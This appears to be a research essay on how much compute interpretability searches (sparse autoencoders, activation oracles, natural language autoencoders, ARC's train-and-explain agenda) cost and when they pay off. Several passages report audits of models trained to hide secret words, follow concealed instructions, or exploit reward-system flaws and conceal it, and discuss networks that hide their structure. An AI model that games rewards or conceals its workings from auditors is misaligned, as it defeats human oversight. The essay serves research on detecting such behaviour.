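ARC's overview suggests using several time limits at once. The advice for a mechanistic estimator might be a sequence of programs, each longer and faster than the last, starting with a short, slow one such as AlphaZero's training script. Each program would reveal structure usable at a different level of compute.

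Finzi and colleagues saw something similar with another cellular automaton, rule 54, which produces patterns that travel and collide. They trained one type of model to predict the final row directly and another to work through the intermediate rows. With little training compute, the direct model did better. Its estimated description grew as training compute increased, probably because it was learning more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly.

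ARC's sequence limits the compute needed to use each program but not the compute needed to find it. For the network containing M, the sequence could start with trying every divisor, continue with a modern factoring algorithm and end with a program that prints one of M's prime factors. Finding the last program still requires factoring M. ARC hopes to avoid such searches by recording structure as training creates it, which would separately limit the compute spent finding programs. The overview calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand how the two ideas fit together.

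#### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity is meant to measure how much structure an observer with limited compute can learn from data. It is derived from an earlier measure called sophistication, which splits the shortest description of an object into a program for its structure and a string for the random remainder, and counts only the program's length.

Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work. The usual definition requires the structure program to stop on every input, which rules out a general-purpose interpreter, because it runs forever when given a program that never stops. With a time limit, an interpreter with a built-in timer meets the requirement. It can serve as the "structure" of any object, with everything specific to the object moved into the remainder. Finzi and colleagues show that time-limited sophistication therefore never exceeds a fixed constant.

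They therefore use programs that assign probabilities to data. If X is the data and T the time limit, P* is the program with the smallest value of

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

among all programs that can calculate a probability or generate a sample within T steps. The length of P* is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For example, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy for any observer with a realistic amount of time, although a short program produced it.

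The time limit T applies only to running P*, so every program that runs fast enough is a candidate, however hard it would be to find. In their proofs, Finzi and colleagues treat the program as advice to an efficient algorithm, so they must assume cryptography that is secure even against attackers with advice.

Yet they describe their approach as a single bound on training and inference (running the trained model), in contrast to an earlier measure that limits only inference. This is true of the way they estimate epiplexity. They look for P* among neural networks and describe each network by its training process, as in prequential coding or Qiu and colleagues' method. Unpacking the description then includes the training. For a network with N weights, D training tokens and D′ tokens of data to evaluate, the condition is

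6ND + 2ND′ ≤ T

With 100 million weights and 5 billion tokens for each purpose, training takes 3 × 10^18 operations and evaluation takes 10^18. Together they fit within 6 × 10^18, a limit that Finzi and colleagues used in one of their comparisons. (The simpler, prequential version is only a rough estimate, partly because nothing guarantees that a program of the estimated length runs within the time limit.)

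The estimate therefore limits the compute for using the network and for its final training run, which is part of the search. Runs with other settings don't count towards T. Trying 20 settings at 3 × 10^18 operations each would take ten times the limit without affecting whether the chosen network qualified. Finzi and colleagues note that better tuning makes the estimates more accurate, so compute that the method doesn't count can still improve its results.

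Later papers interpret the limit in different ways. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) replaces T with limits on the number of weights and on inference compute, both of which concern use. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) treats epiplexity as a measure of which structure is available to an observer, and studies what it takes to learn that structure as a separate problem. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to limiting the search, with a version of epiplexity that measures what an agent learns within a budget of compute, time or data. That budget would cover the whole of S only if it included the failed runs.

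## When does spreading the cost over many questions pay?

Each question that someone answers with an explanation instead of brute force saves b − u. The search has paid for itself when these savings add up to S, which happens after

N* = S / (b − u)

questions, the break-even number. If u is at least b, there are no savings to add up, however often people reuse the explanation.

We can also write the formula as N* = (S/b) / (1 − u/b). If using the explanation takes a tenth of the compute of brute force, N* is 1.11 × S/b. If it takes a thousandth, N* is 1.001 × S/b. A thousandfold speed-up therefore breaks even only slightly sooner than a tenfold one, and we can't calculate N* from either speed-up without also knowing S.

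### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer trained a network on 10^13 tokens. Training takes as much compute per token as three forward passes, so the whole run took as much as 3 × 10^13 single-token forward passes. A search that uses 1% of that compute takes as much as 3 × 10^11 passes.

The questions are about how often the network produces some output, which is typically once in 100 inputs. To estimate a frequency p with a typical relative error of r, plain sampling needs (1 − p)/(pr²) inputs. For p = 0.01 and r = 10%, that is 9,900, or about 10^4. If each input is one token long and u is negligible, the search breaks even after 3 × 10^11 / 10^4 = 3 × 10^7 questions.

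The network's size doesn't affect this number, because a bigger network makes the search and the sampling more expensive in the same proportion. If the search takes a fraction f of the training compute, D is the number of training tokens, and each question needs n inputs of t tokens, then

N* = 3fD / (nt(1 − u/b))

| Change to the example | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^7 |
| The search takes 0.04% of training compute, like the SAEs for Gemma 2 27B | 1.2 × 10^6 |
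| The search takes 46%, like the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| Each input is 1,000 tokens long | 3 × 10^4 |
| The relative error has to be 1% | 3 × 10^5 |
| The output occurs once in a million inputs | 3,000 |
| Using the explanation takes 90% of the compute of brute force | 3 × 10^8 |

The effects of these changes multiply. With 1,000-token inputs and the search that uses the least compute, 1,200 questions are enough to make up for the compute spent searching. The figure for one-in-a-million outputs overstates the explanation's advantage, though, because it assumes plain sampling, which nobody would use for such rare outputs if importance sampling worked.

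The most doubtful assumption is that u is negligible. Analysing an input with an SAE, for example, requires first running the network on that input, so an SAE saves compute on a question about averages only if it needs fewer inputs than sampling does.

#### Reusing the samples

Brute force can also use the same runs to answer many questions. When Wu and Hilton ran a model on billions of random inputs, they got the frequencies of all 48,262 possible next tokens from the same runs. If all the questions in the example are about outputs on the same kind of input, someone can record 10^4 runs and answer every question from the record. Brute force then takes 10^4 passes in total, so a search that takes 3 × 10^11 passes never saves compute, however many questions there are.

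Suppose the N questions fall into G groups, and one set of runs answers everything in a group. The explanation takes less compute if

S + Nu < Gb

If u is negligible, the search in the example saves compute overall only if there are at least 3 × 10^7 groups, such as different contexts that each need their own samples. Asking more questions about the same context doesn't help.

### Explainers that people train once and query cheaply

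Some researchers have built explanations to make u small. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) did this for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the parts of the input. A part's Shapley value is an average of how much it changes the prediction when added to each possible combination of the other parts. With 20 parts there are about a million combinations, so most methods sample some of them, and they start again for every input.

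FastSHAP trains a second network to estimate all the values in one forward pass. Jethani and colleagues report that this pass is orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input. With u that low, N* is nearly S/b, the number of inputs the older methods could have explained with the compute used to train the second network.

#### Activation oracles

More recent explainers are language models that describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about its activations. A user runs the original model on some text, inserts the resulting activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, whether the text's sentiment is positive. The oracle learned from about a million examples (65 million tokens). Its training tasks included answering yes-or-no questions, answering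 questions about hidden instructions, and guessing the text just before or after the activations.

Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on one H200, a similar chip, for Llama 3.3 70B. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, each training run was equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^9 single-token passes of its model, less than 1/250 of the search in the worked example. These figures don't include the other versions that Karvonen and colleagues trained to compare data mixtures and learning rates.

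To answer one question, the oracle needs a run of the original model and reads and writes perhaps 100 to 200 tokens. But asking the original model the same question in words takes about as much compute. When the model answers correctly, b − u is close to zero or negative, so the oracle can't save enough compute to make up for its training. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but that simple prompting also did this well.

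They therefore tested it mainly on models whose outputs conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B produced hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a version of Llama followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle matched or beat the best prompt-only method on two of the three tests of this kind.

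The break-even number applies only when another method reaches the same accuracy, because otherwise there is no b to save. One comparison by Karvonen and colleagues meets this condition. They compared the oracle with Activation Difference Lens, which finds how fine-tuning has changed a model by amplifying the difference between the activations before and after. Activation Difference Lens needs no training, but they had to generate about 100 texts to tune it for each new model. The oracle needed no tuning, and both methods scored about 2 out of 5. If each text is 200 tokens long, tuning takes 2 × 10^4 passes per model, and the oracle breaks even after about 55,000 models. This estimate ignores u and the compute for judging the texts. Few developers have that many fine-tuned versions to check.

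Oracles also make confident mistakes, and reducing these raises u. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted its answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. A single attempt was right 46.6% of the time. With the filter, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one, so each accepted answer took about 52 attempts.

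Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one. With the same 50 million training tokens, the oracle's score on a range of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But when they trained oracles further on specific classification tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations.

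#### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both train first on summaries written by a third model, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

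For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the share of variance the reconstruction captures from 38% to 71%. At half the chips' peak speed, 576 chip-hours is equivalent to about 1.9 × 10^10 single-token passes, not counting the summaries or the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning often runs well below half the peak speed, so the true number may be lower.

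A smaller NLA training recipe takes a similar number of passes to an activation oracle. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B with 500 steps, a batch size of 256 and groups of eight descriptions. If every activation in a batch gets eight descriptions, the run generates about a million. The reinforcement learning then takes at most about 1.4 × 10^9 passes, assuming 200 tokens per description and up to seven passes per token for generation and training.

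NLAs take far more compute to use than oracles. Each description is around 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript takes about 500 times as much compute as running the model on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

Describing only some of the tokens takes less compute but can miss important ones. To find out whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, the researchers described 50 tokens in each response, which took about 25,000 passes per response. In one test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA detected the suspicion less often than a reader of the response would have. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so the 50 tokens were a small part of each.

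NLAs did better in an audit of a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. An AI agent with an NLA could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help. But NLAs' descriptions also contain false claims about the text they describe, and a description can identify an activation without being very useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

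### What counts as reuse?

An explanation is easy to reuse when the network stays the same and the new inputs resemble those used in the search. But developers keep changing their networks. If the network in the worked example stays in use for six months, people have to use the explanation to answer roughly 165,000 questions a day, or about two per second, to reach 3 × 10^7. Questions about later checkpoints and fine-tuned versions can also count toward that total if the explanation still works on them.

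Tests on pruned networks, which have had a share of their weights removed, give some idea of how well SAEs still work after a network changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests Google DeepMind's ready-made SAEs on pruned Gemma models. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. Removing half of the weights raised this to 2.4% with a pruning method that takes activations into account, and to 7.7% with one that simply removes the smallest weights. Removing the smallest weights also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. On Gemma 2 2B, where the SAE was much less accurate to begin with, removing the smallest half of the weights raised the unexplained variance from 27% to 53%.

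Fine-tuning changes weights instead of removing them, and it may add concepts that were absent from the SAE's training data. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether features still mean the same thing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on artificial data with known true features. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

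In the Anthropic audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their SAE on general text that didn't include the documents from which the model had learned about flaws in reward systems. The SAE had features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them. In earlier work that they cite, an SAE trained on those documents did help the auditing agent. An SAE trained before fine-tuning could easily have the same gap, and would then miss exactly what an auditor wants to find.

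#### Explainers on fine-tuned models

The evidence on fine-tuning is more direct for NLAs. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs for four models still worked on fine-tuned versions without further training. For each model there were 20 versions that each hid a secret word. The researchers used neutral prompts as well as prompts about the secret, and measured the change in the share of variance that the NLA could reconstruct:

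| Original model | Change on prompts about the secret | Change on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

After fine-tuning, three of the four NLAs worked about as well as before, or better. The Llama NLA became much worse on prompts about the secret, but it had been so accurate at first that it still matched the Qwen NLA's results on the original Qwen model. Fine-tuning moved activations three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones, so a check that used only neutral prompts would have missed most of the damage.

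These were all small changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried the NLA on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, and found it was no longer usable.

Activation oracles also still work to some extent after the model they interpret has been lightly fine-tuned. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs only on the original models, then used them on all the secret-keeping versions. They warn that these versions were narrowly fine-tuned, and that real fine-tuning changes a model in many more ways.

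Reusing an explainer on an unrelated model is harder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the need to train a new explainer for each model as a limitation that other researchers are trying to remove. Karvonen and colleagues cite studies in which explainers could interpret a different model's activations, but one of these studies found that models explain their own workings better than those of another model.

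#### Refreshing an explanation

When an explanation stops working, researchers may be able to update it instead of starting again. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the Qwen NLA on differences between the original model and six of the fine-tuned versions. On seven held-out versions, its descriptions then named the secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. The same training improved the NLA for Gemma 3 12B much less, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

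Suppose an update takes R units of compute for each new version, and people ask k questions about each of V versions. The explanation saves compute if

S + VR < Vk(b − u)

If R is at least k(b − u), updating the explanation for a version takes at least as much compute as it saves on that version, so having more versions doesn't help offset the original search. In the worked example, an update that takes a tenth of the original search, or 3 × 10^10 passes, uses up the savings from the first 3 × 10^6 questions about each version. Only the savings from further questions offset the original search.

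### SAEs against cheaper methods

If a method can answer the same questions without an explanation and with less compute than brute force, b should be the compute for that method. People have compared SAEs with several such methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared classifiers trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with classifiers trained on the SAE features that differed most between the two labels. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked whichever classifier did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data.

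SAE classifiers were chosen for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and making them available lowered the average score slightly. They also gave no overall advantage when training data was scarce or one label was much rarer than the other. In tests with incorrect labels or altered inputs, they generally did worse than ordinary classifiers. For instance, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did little better than chance on French translations.

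Kantamneni and colleagues used ready-made SAEs and compared only accuracy, without counting the compute spent training the SAEs. The SAE classifiers were still less accurate than ordinary linear classifiers. Counting the training compute would not have changed the ranking, because the SAE classifiers also had a higher u, the compute per question. Both kinds of classifier need a run of the model, but the SAE version also has to run the encoder, which takes about 1.2 × 10^8 operations for the narrowest SAE. An ordinary linear classifier takes about 7,000. A method that takes more compute per question and gives worse answers has no break-even number of questions.

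The SAE's advantage depended heavily on the alternative it was compared with. When the researchers combined SAE features from all the tokens in a text, the SAE won on 19.6% of tasks against a classifier that used only the last token. When they let the classifier combine tokens too, the SAE won on 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

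A Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, got a similar result in 2025. They tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute, which is partly why the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They ranked the methods by detection performance and did not count the compute spent training the SAEs.

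#### SAEs for analysing text

SAEs do better when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used an SAE to study collections of text. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of the SAE's 65,536 features were active. A feature that was active much more often in one collection than in another pointed to a difference between them. They compared ten models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts and found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguities more often than the other nine.

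The alternative was to have a language model read pairs of answers and describe the differences. Jiang and colleagues report that this used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method and found smaller differences. Their count includes the tokens for relabelling features but not the compute for training the SAE, which the company Goodfire supplied already trained, along with 61,521 feature labels.

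We can roughly calculate how much that omission matters. Suppose the SAE was trained on a billion tokens, labelling took as much compute per feature as in the earlier labelling example, answers average 500 tokens, and the language model in the alternative method has 70 billion weights.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE, including running Llama up to layer 50 | 9.4 × 10^19 |
| Labelling its features | 3.4 × 10^19 |
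| One comparison with the SAE, relabelling 200 features | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| One comparison with the language model | 1.3 × 10^18 |

The SAE then breaks even after about 170 comparisons. If the later comparisons use the same answers, for example to pick out a different one of the ten models, the features are already recorded and the SAE breaks even after a little over 100. But if a language model with 20 billion weights can make the comparisons, each one takes only 3.6 × 10^17 operations. The SAE needs more than that for each comparison on new text, so it never breaks even there, although it could still save compute when people reuse recorded features.

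This kind of SAE works on answers from any model, including future ones, because Llama processes only the text. Its features may become less suitable as the texts become less like its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that retrieving texts by their properties worked best when the texts resembled those used to label the features. They also note that SAEs take more compute than ordinary embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers without readable meanings. Where either could be used, the extra compute is justified only if SAEs give better results.

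### Who chooses N?

The main weakness of amortized accounting is that N is a forecast. Someone has to choose it before the questions arrive, usually the person who wants to run the search or has just run it. With a large enough N, the compute per question looks small for any search. Forecasts can also be too low when other people reuse the results, as Kantamneni and colleagues' study and the pruning experiments did with SAEs that Google DeepMind had released to everyone.

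One way to check a forecast that a search will break even is to ask whether anyone would approve the compute to answer the same questions by brute force. Brute force takes Nb for N questions, and if N is at least N*, then Nb is at least S, the compute used by the search. In the worked example, S is 1% of the training compute. If nobody would approve that much compute for answering the questions directly, many of the 3 × 10^7 questions probably aren't worth asking.

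A stricter rule is to count only questions that people have already asked. This needs no forecast, but it gives every new explanation a high compute per question, including those that will turn out to be very useful. It is also easy to abuse, because someone can use a script to put a million pointless questions to an explanation. A question should count only if someone would otherwise have used brute force to answer it.

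The number of questions already asked can also help someone decide when to start a search. Computer scientists study this choice as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how many more days they will ski. The corresponding rule is to use brute force for the first N* questions and search only if more arrive, so no compute is wasted on a search that isn't needed. When more do arrive, the total is 2S + Nu, compared with S + Nu for searching at the start. The rule therefore never takes more than twice the compute of the best choice.

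It does require estimating S, b and u before the search begins. These are easier to check than N, because other people can look at how much compute similar searches used and measure u on a smaller network. The person who wants to run the search can still choose an optimistic S, but once the search is over they will have to report the compute it actually used.

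## Can an explanation be found for no more than it cost to train the model?

To calculate a break-even number before a search begins, someone has to estimate S, and an estimate based on earlier searches could be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that S has a general limit. It wants to build the explanation while the network trains, using at most a constant multiple of the training compute:

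S ≤ C × training compute

C has to stay the same as networks grow. Google DeepMind's SAEs took less than half of the training compute of each Gemma 2 model, so they are within the limit even if C is 1. But SAEs explain only part of what a model does. ARC wants an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling, and nobody knows whether a search within the limit can find such an explanation for a language model.

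### The argument from size

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano argued that finding an explanation plausibly takes no more compute than training the model. His argument assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores candidates. Searching for an explanation is then much like training a network, because both involve searching many candidates for a better score. ARC didn't have that definition in 2022 and treated finding one as a separate problem.

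Christiano first considers the hope that explanations are no larger than the networks they explain. His example is explaining why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. An explanation made of 175 billion numbers would be too long for a person to read, but a computer could search for it.

The simplest search tries every candidate. If a network takes n bits to write down and testing one takes w operations, finding the best network takes about 2^n × w operations. If its explanation takes m bits and scoring a candidate takes v operations, finding the explanation takes about 2^m × v. The second search therefore takes no more compute than the first if m is no larger than n and v is no larger than w.

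Nobody trains networks that way, so Christiano repeats the argument for local search, which makes small random changes to a network and keeps one that lowers the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). If a useful change takes k bits to specify, the search needs about 2^k tries. If someone already has a good explanation of the network before the change, and updating that explanation also takes at most k bits, then finding the update takes about 2^k tries too. With k = 20, each search takes about a million tries. If the explanation needed a 30-bit change instead, each update would take about a thousand times as many tries as the training step.

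This version assumes more than the first. The explanation has to stay small throughout training and change as gradually as the weights do. A network that slowly replaced memorised answers with a general rule might not meet the second condition, because its explanation might have to switch all at once.

Real training uses gradient descent, which is harder to analyse. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent, but he doesn't prove this.

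### When the explanation is larger than the model

Christiano himself gives a case in which the explanation is larger than the model. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, an "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are. He estimates that these rules take about 200 bits to write down. But the reason for some regularity in the grid's behaviour might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to specify. Searching through every such pattern would take 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many tries as searching through every set of rules that fits into 200 bits.

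His way around this uses the compute needed to run the model. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can produce a noticeable regularity only if they often emerge from random starting grids. Someone who simulates as many random cells as the model does should therefore find gliders about as soon as gliders start to matter.

The same reasoning applies to the 250-cell pattern. In a random starting grid where each cell is equally likely to be on or off, the pattern appears at about one position in 2^250. The model would have to simulate an enormous grid before the pattern had any effect, unless the rules tend to produce the pattern from simpler ones. In either case, a search that simulates as much as the model does has a similar chance of finding the pattern.

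The proposed limit is therefore the compute needed to find the model plus the compute needed to run it. For the Game of Life, nearly all of that compute goes to running the model. For a language model trained on 10^13 tokens, a single run adds almost nothing to the training compute. If a search during a run has to be repeated for every question, its compute counts in the use compute, u, rather than in S.

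ARC had neither a strong argument that the limit holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. Christiano compared the limit with another unproved assumption, that it is feasible to tell apart different causes of the same prediction. For example, a model may predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts that a person will stand there, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. If no feasible method could learn to separate these cases even from perfectly labelled examples, failing to find explanations would be part of a more basic problem.

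Four years later, *Returning to ARC* still describes the idea as a bet. Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people have found and then explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. It's unclear how well this evidence applies to phenomena that gradient descent finds in networks with billions of weights.

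### Training and explaining together

The matching sampling principle (MSP) in its main form requires only that suitable advice exists. The Alignment Research Center also has a "train and explain" version, which requires an algorithm that finds the advice. It uses two algorithms:

- T, the training algorithm, turns a random seed s into weights θ = T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choice of training data at each step.
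- E, the explaining algorithm, turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(s).

As before, M is the network, G is the mechanistic estimator, c is a random context and x is the rest of the input. For each type of network there should be a G, and for each T an E, such that for every tolerance ε:

Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T)

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

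E with a subscript is still an average. G also has the same running-time limit as in the main version, about 1/ε² runs of the network.

E receives the seed, so it can repeat every step of training and record what happens. The main version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited compute, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice.

This limit, like the expected compute of a search procedure, leaves out the compute spent designing E, even though each training algorithm may need a different E. Averaging over seeds likewise makes it hard to hide ready-made explanations in E.

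That average also weakens the guarantee. If the variance is the same for every seed, G could meet the limit on average with no error on 999 networks out of 1,000 and a squared error 1,000 times the limit on the last one. Anyone worried about a rare, dangerous network would want to know more than the average.

#### A 100% surcharge

ARC calls the extra compute an alignment tax, meaning the additional resources needed to make an AI system safe. If finding π takes as long as finding θ, the tax is 100%, which ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The formula allows any constant factor, so a search that took fifty times the training compute would also satisfy it.

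The limit on the size of π helps keep the constant low, because a short π is quicker to learn. ARC also has a more philosophical reason to think that π doesn't need to be much larger than the network. It would consider it an outrageous coincidence if a network had far more independent structure than its weights could hold.

For Gemma 2 27B, a 100% tax would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about 2,400 times the compute used to train its SAEs. Whether this pays depends mainly on how rare the outputs are. In the earlier worked example, training took as much compute as 3 × 10^13 single-token passes. With C = 1, the search takes the same amount. If using the explanation takes negligible compute, the break-even numbers for estimates with a 10% relative error are:

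| How often the output occurs | Runs needed for plain sampling | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 inputs | 10^4 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Once in a million | 10^8 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Once in a billion | 10^11 | 300 |
| Once in a trillion | 10^14 | 1 |

For the rarest outputs, the explanation would take less compute than plain sampling even under one-off accounting. ARC is most interested in these cases, but under the MSP, G only has to match sampling. For u to be negligible at these error rates, G would have to do far better than sampling, which ARC expects for highly structured networks but hasn't shown.

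#### Advice that nobody can check

G doesn't have to verify that π is true. In the "train and explain" version, the accuracy requirement already applies to E's output, so a separate check wouldn't improve the average accuracy.

Requiring a check could also rule out useful advice, as in the earlier example of a network picked for its unusual average output. If T picks the network, E has access to the selection process and can record it in π. But someone who has only the finished weights can't confirm that record without repeating something like the original selection.

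The guarantee applies only to advice from E. If a developer, or the network itself, supplied a different π, G would have no protection against false statements in it. Compact proofs avoid this problem because anyone can check them, but in exchange they give weaker results when a network contains structureless noise.

### Why watch the training?

Most of the search methods described so far start with a finished network. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have generally studied which mechanisms trained networks contain rather than how and why those mechanisms form. ARC wants to follow the training process because a finished network might have structure that no feasible search can find.

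Cryptographers study programs that rewrite other programs to hide how they work. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same length do exactly the same thing, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The Alignment Research Center says in its 2026 overview that most cryptographers believe this is possible. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

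Watching training can help E explain, for example, the network whose weights contain M, the product of two large primes. If the training algorithm chose the primes and then multiplied them, E could record them before the multiplication, using almost no compute. To recover them from the finished weights, E would have to factor M.

If T had instead copied M from a list of numbers that nobody has factored, E would have nothing to record. This wouldn't break the MSP, because only two inputs out of roughly 2^1024 make the network output TRUE. G could estimate the average as zero, and random sampling would almost certainly give the same answer. So the MSP doesn't require E to solve a hard problem that training never solved.

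ARC imagines adding each new fact to π as the network learns it. The fact might be scientific, for example that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or it might be a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. If the network later used the fact in a harmful plan, G would have access to it too. In its overview, ARC accepts that this could be described, very loosely, as training a second model that is known to be honest.

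The case for watching training is strongest if the network's structure has been deliberately hidden. No evidence so far shows that ordinary gradient descent obfuscates weights as thoroughly as a cryptographer could, and researchers have found some real structure in finished networks. But ARC wants a method that would also work on a network that had learned to conceal what it does, so the method can't rely on the weights being easy to read.

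Watching is also less practical when developers start from a model they have already trained and train it further, as they often do, because much of its structure is already in place. If they kept the seed, data and code, and could reproduce the same weights, E could replay the original training. This would take about as much compute as the first run, which is still within a constant multiple. Otherwise, they might have to train a new model from scratch.

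### Explaining more than the model knows

A former ARC researcher raised another objection to the limit in 2025. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A score that rewards deeper explanations would favor one that includes the theory of gravity. Finding that explanation would mean working out something the model hasn't learned, so the training compute would no longer indicate how long the search should take.

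Stopping the search at the limit would keep S down, but the search might use up its compute on gravity before reaching anything that matters for safety. ARC's idea at the time was to score explanations so that the search concentrated on important behaviour and on what the model had learned. The researcher didn't see how to define either well enough, and considered solving this problem crucial to explaining anything interesting.

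Some facts have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The search has to treat this as a fact about the data. But a search that treated "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way would miss the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect.

ARC answered in 2026 that it no longer needs to choose which behaviours to explain. It now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that training builds up gradually and that helps to answer typical questions about the network. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC says this explanation should capture all the structure the network has learned. The network's behaviour also contains an enormous amount of unstructured detail, and G would work out more of it the longer it ran.

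Learned structure counts towards S, and unstructured detail counts towards u. For the earlier circuit with 100 inputs, finding out that only ten matter counts towards S, and running the combinations of those ten counts towards u.

A very specific question may still need extra advice. If the question takes n bits to state, ARC expects to need up to about n more bits in π. Someone would have to find those bits for each such question, so the compute spent finding them would belong in u, and the limit on S wouldn't cover it.

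ARC would learn facts about the world separately, from the training data, much as the model does, and then take them as given when explaining the model's behaviour. One such fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC expects that a preference for simple facts would allow this one but exclude "the model always behaves well", which is nearly as complicated as the model, so the model's good behaviour would still have to be explained. ARC has spent little time on this part so far.

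The new plan partly answers the objection about gravity, because π can record the two facts separately if the model stores them separately. However, ARC does not yet have a training method that produces the π it has described. Until it does, a search could still run out of compute before finding all the important structure.

### Results on trained networks

The Alignment Research Center reported partial progress in 2025 on a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the second layer, v, so that the network matches some target function. G has to estimate the network's average output on normally distributed random inputs, and E has to produce the advice from a full record of the training in time proportional to the record's length.

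ARC's method for random networks keeps track of simple statistics of the activations, such as averages and correlations between pairs. That doesn't work here, because training can choose v so that more complicated statistics matter most. ARC instead works with the number that the network computes just before its final activation function:

1. Approximate this number by a polynomial in the inputs.
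2. Store the polynomial's coefficients in π, grouped by degree.
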